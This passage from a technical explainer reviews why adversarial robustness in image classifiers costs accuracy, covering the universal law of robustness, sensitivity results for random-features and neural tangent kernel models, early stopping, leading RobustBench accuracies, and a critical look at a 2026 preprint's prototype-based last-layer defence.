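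The amount of data also affects whether adversarial training reduces accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues find that, compared with ordinary training, it lowers the standard risk when there are fewer examples than weights and raises it when there are plenty of examples. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training limits the size of the weights, which helps when the model would otherwise fit the noise in a small sample but adds unnecessary error when the data already determine the weights well.

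For images, some of the best evidence that more examples help is that adding synthetic training images raised the certified accuracies of 1-Lipschitz networks.

### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke proved a "universal law of robustness", which relates the Lipschitz constant of a model to its size. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

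√(nd/p)

where d is the number of input dimensions and the inputs have a typical length of 1.

The proof, roughly, starts from the fact that a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by only about L/√d over typical inputs when the dimension d is large. The probability that any one such function matches the noise in n labels is therefore only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound on L.

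A model needs only about n parameters to memorise n labels, but about nd to memorise them smoothly, where d is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Even the smaller version of LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network, has more parameters than that, yet its certified accuracy was limited. This doesn't contradict the law of robustness, which gives a necessary condition and leaves constant factors open. The law also doesn't apply to models that don't memorise noisy labels.

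Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, investigate when a large number of parameters is enough. They measure the sensitivity of a model f at a test input z by

‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖

To first order, perturbing z by 1% of its length can change the output by up to 1% of the model's sensitivity. A model is robust in this sense if its sensitivity stays bounded as the numbers of dimensions and training examples grow.

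Bombari and colleagues first study random-features models, two-layer networks in which only the last layer is trained and the first keeps its random initial weights. For many common activations, they prove that the sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n, the number of examples, however many features the model has. The proof assumes that n grows more slowly than about d^1.5. These models can therefore have enough parameters to satisfy the universal law and still not be robust.

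The result is different for the neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a network by its first-order response to changes in its weights. If the activation is even, meaning that it gives the same output for x and −x, the model's sensitivity is of order √(nd/p), the lowest that the universal law permits. The model therefore becomes robust once p is large compared with nd.

The activation also mattered in experiments on random-features models, using artificial data and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sensitivity was much higher with tanh than with x², an even function. More parameters can therefore help some models, but the benefit depends on the architecture. Both kinds of model are much simpler than the networks that lead current benchmarks.

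### Training method

Training can also miss a robust model that the architecture is able to represent. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero learns features with high variance first. With unlimited data and very small steps, the weight of an independent feature with variance v after training time t is

w*_i(1 − e^(−vt))

In the two-feature example, the first weight approaches its true value 100 times as fast as the second. At t = 5, the weights are about (0.99, 0.49), and the adversarial risk at ε = 0.2 is 1.29, close to the minimum of 1.27. Training to convergence gives the true weights and a risk of 4.04. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that, for any ℓ2 attack, stopping training at the right time gives an adversarial risk within a factor of about 1.69 of the minimum.

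Early stopping can fail if the attacker can change some features more than others. Scetbon and Dohmatob give an example with two features of equal variance, in which the attacker can move the first much further than the second. The first feature has a small weight, so dropping it would reduce accuracy only slightly and remove most of the risk. But gradient descent learns both weights at the same relative speed, so stopping early can't remove the first without also removing the second. The ratio of the resulting risk to the minimum can be arbitrarily large.

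Scetbon and Dohmatob make early stopping work again by rescaling the features to suit the attack before training. With a suitable scale, gradient descent learns the vulnerable features more slowly. This method requires knowing the form of the attack in advance. They also cite a proof by Vardi and colleagues (2022) that gradient descent on two-layer networks can converge to weights that are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

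Some researchers change the training objective instead. Jin and colleagues treat a network's weights as random variables and add a penalty that reduces correlations between them. They report that this improves both ordinary adversarial training and several of its variants. They derive the penalty from an upper bound on the robust error on new data:

robust error on new data ≤ robust error on training data + a term that depends on the weights

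The earlier bounds that this work builds on contain the product of every layer's largest singular value. That product can run into the millions even for a small digit classifier, so the bound on the error can be far above 100%. Such a bound can suggest a useful penalty, but only experiments can show whether the penalty works.

### The best measured accuracies

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2026 preprint by Kai Wang, includes new measurements of several leading adversarially trained networks. These are the results for the networks it lists as first on RobustBench for each image dataset. All attacks use the ℓ∞ norm.

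| Images | ε | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 74.1% | 19.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.7% | 30.9 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.5% | 58.3% | 20.2 points |

Wang used three of the four attacks in AutoAttack, two based on gradients and one that only queries the model. To save computation, he ran the gradient attacks for 40 steps instead of the usual 100 and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. For ImageNet, he used 5,000 images. He estimates that his robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard.

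The papers introducing these three networks date from 2023 and 2024, so the leading results seem to have changed little by the time of Wang's comparison. A second ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of 58.5%, slightly higher than the first-ranked network's, but the difference is too small to matter in a sample of this size.

On CIFAR-10, the best robust network combines fairly high robust accuracy with a standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) above 93%, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network on RobustBench. This small gap isn't enough to conclude that robustness barely reduces standard accuracy, because the robust network had the benefit of 300 million synthetic images. A fair comparison would train the same network on the same images without attacks.

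### Inner products or distances

Wang also proposes a new explanation for the trade-off, based on a network's last layer. This layer usually scores each class i by the inner product w_iᵀz, where z is the vector of features that the earlier layers extract from the image. The layer could instead store a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class and choose the class whose prototype is closest to z in ℓ2 distance. Wang argues that inner products are more sensitive than distances, which makes them better at separating similar classes but easier to attack.

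The argument compares proportional changes in individual scores. If z is almost perpendicular to w_i, their inner product is close to zero, so a slight change is proportionally large. The distance between two nearly perpendicular vectors isn't close to zero, so the same change has a smaller proportional effect. In an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Wang found that the angle between an image's features and a class's weights averaged 67 degrees for the image's own class and 90 degrees for other classes.

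But a label depends on differences between scores, which proportional changes in single scores don't determine. A distance classifier, like the nearest-image classifier in Gao and colleagues' example, is equivalent to an inner-product classifier with a constant added for each class. With the same prototypes, the two give the same labels and have the same adversarial examples. Any difference in robustness must therefore come from different prototypes or features, not from measuring distances. Wang acknowledges that the effect of his sensitivity measure on the final prediction is an open question.

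His proposed defence replaces the last layer of an adversarially trained network with a combination of two kinds of prototype, one averaged over the training images and one averaged over the batch the network is classifying. The original inner-product layer assigns the images in the batch to classes. An image's label can therefore depend on the other images in its batch, and the prototypes can change abruptly when an attack alters one of these assignments.

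Such jumps make gradients unreliable for an attacker, so a standard attack can fail even when harmful perturbations exist. Wang therefore attacks two easier substitutes, the original network and a smoothed version of the defence, and tests the resulting images on the actual defence. He also uses the attack that needs no gradients.

Under this procedure, the defence raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by only 0.4 points and standard accuracy didn't change. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.6%, while standard accuracy fell from 78.5% to 78.0%.

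The comparison isn't fully fair, even though both versions face the same attack settings. The attacks can follow the original network's gradients directly but must use substitutes for the defence, so they are more likely to miss perturbations that would fool it. That alone could produce a two-point gain. The results also come from a single-author preprint with limited computing resources, and each CIFAR figure is based on 2,500 images.

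Wang's tests of simpler versions of the defence give mixed support for his explanation. Replacing the last layer with a plain distance classifier raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.6 points under one gradient attack. On ImageNet, a version that kept only the distance-based decision had 55.1% robust accuracy, 3.2 points below the original network. Wang attributes the drop to the difficulty of separating 1,000 classes by distance. An attack designed for the full defence and run on all the test images would better show whether the defence improves on the networks in the table.
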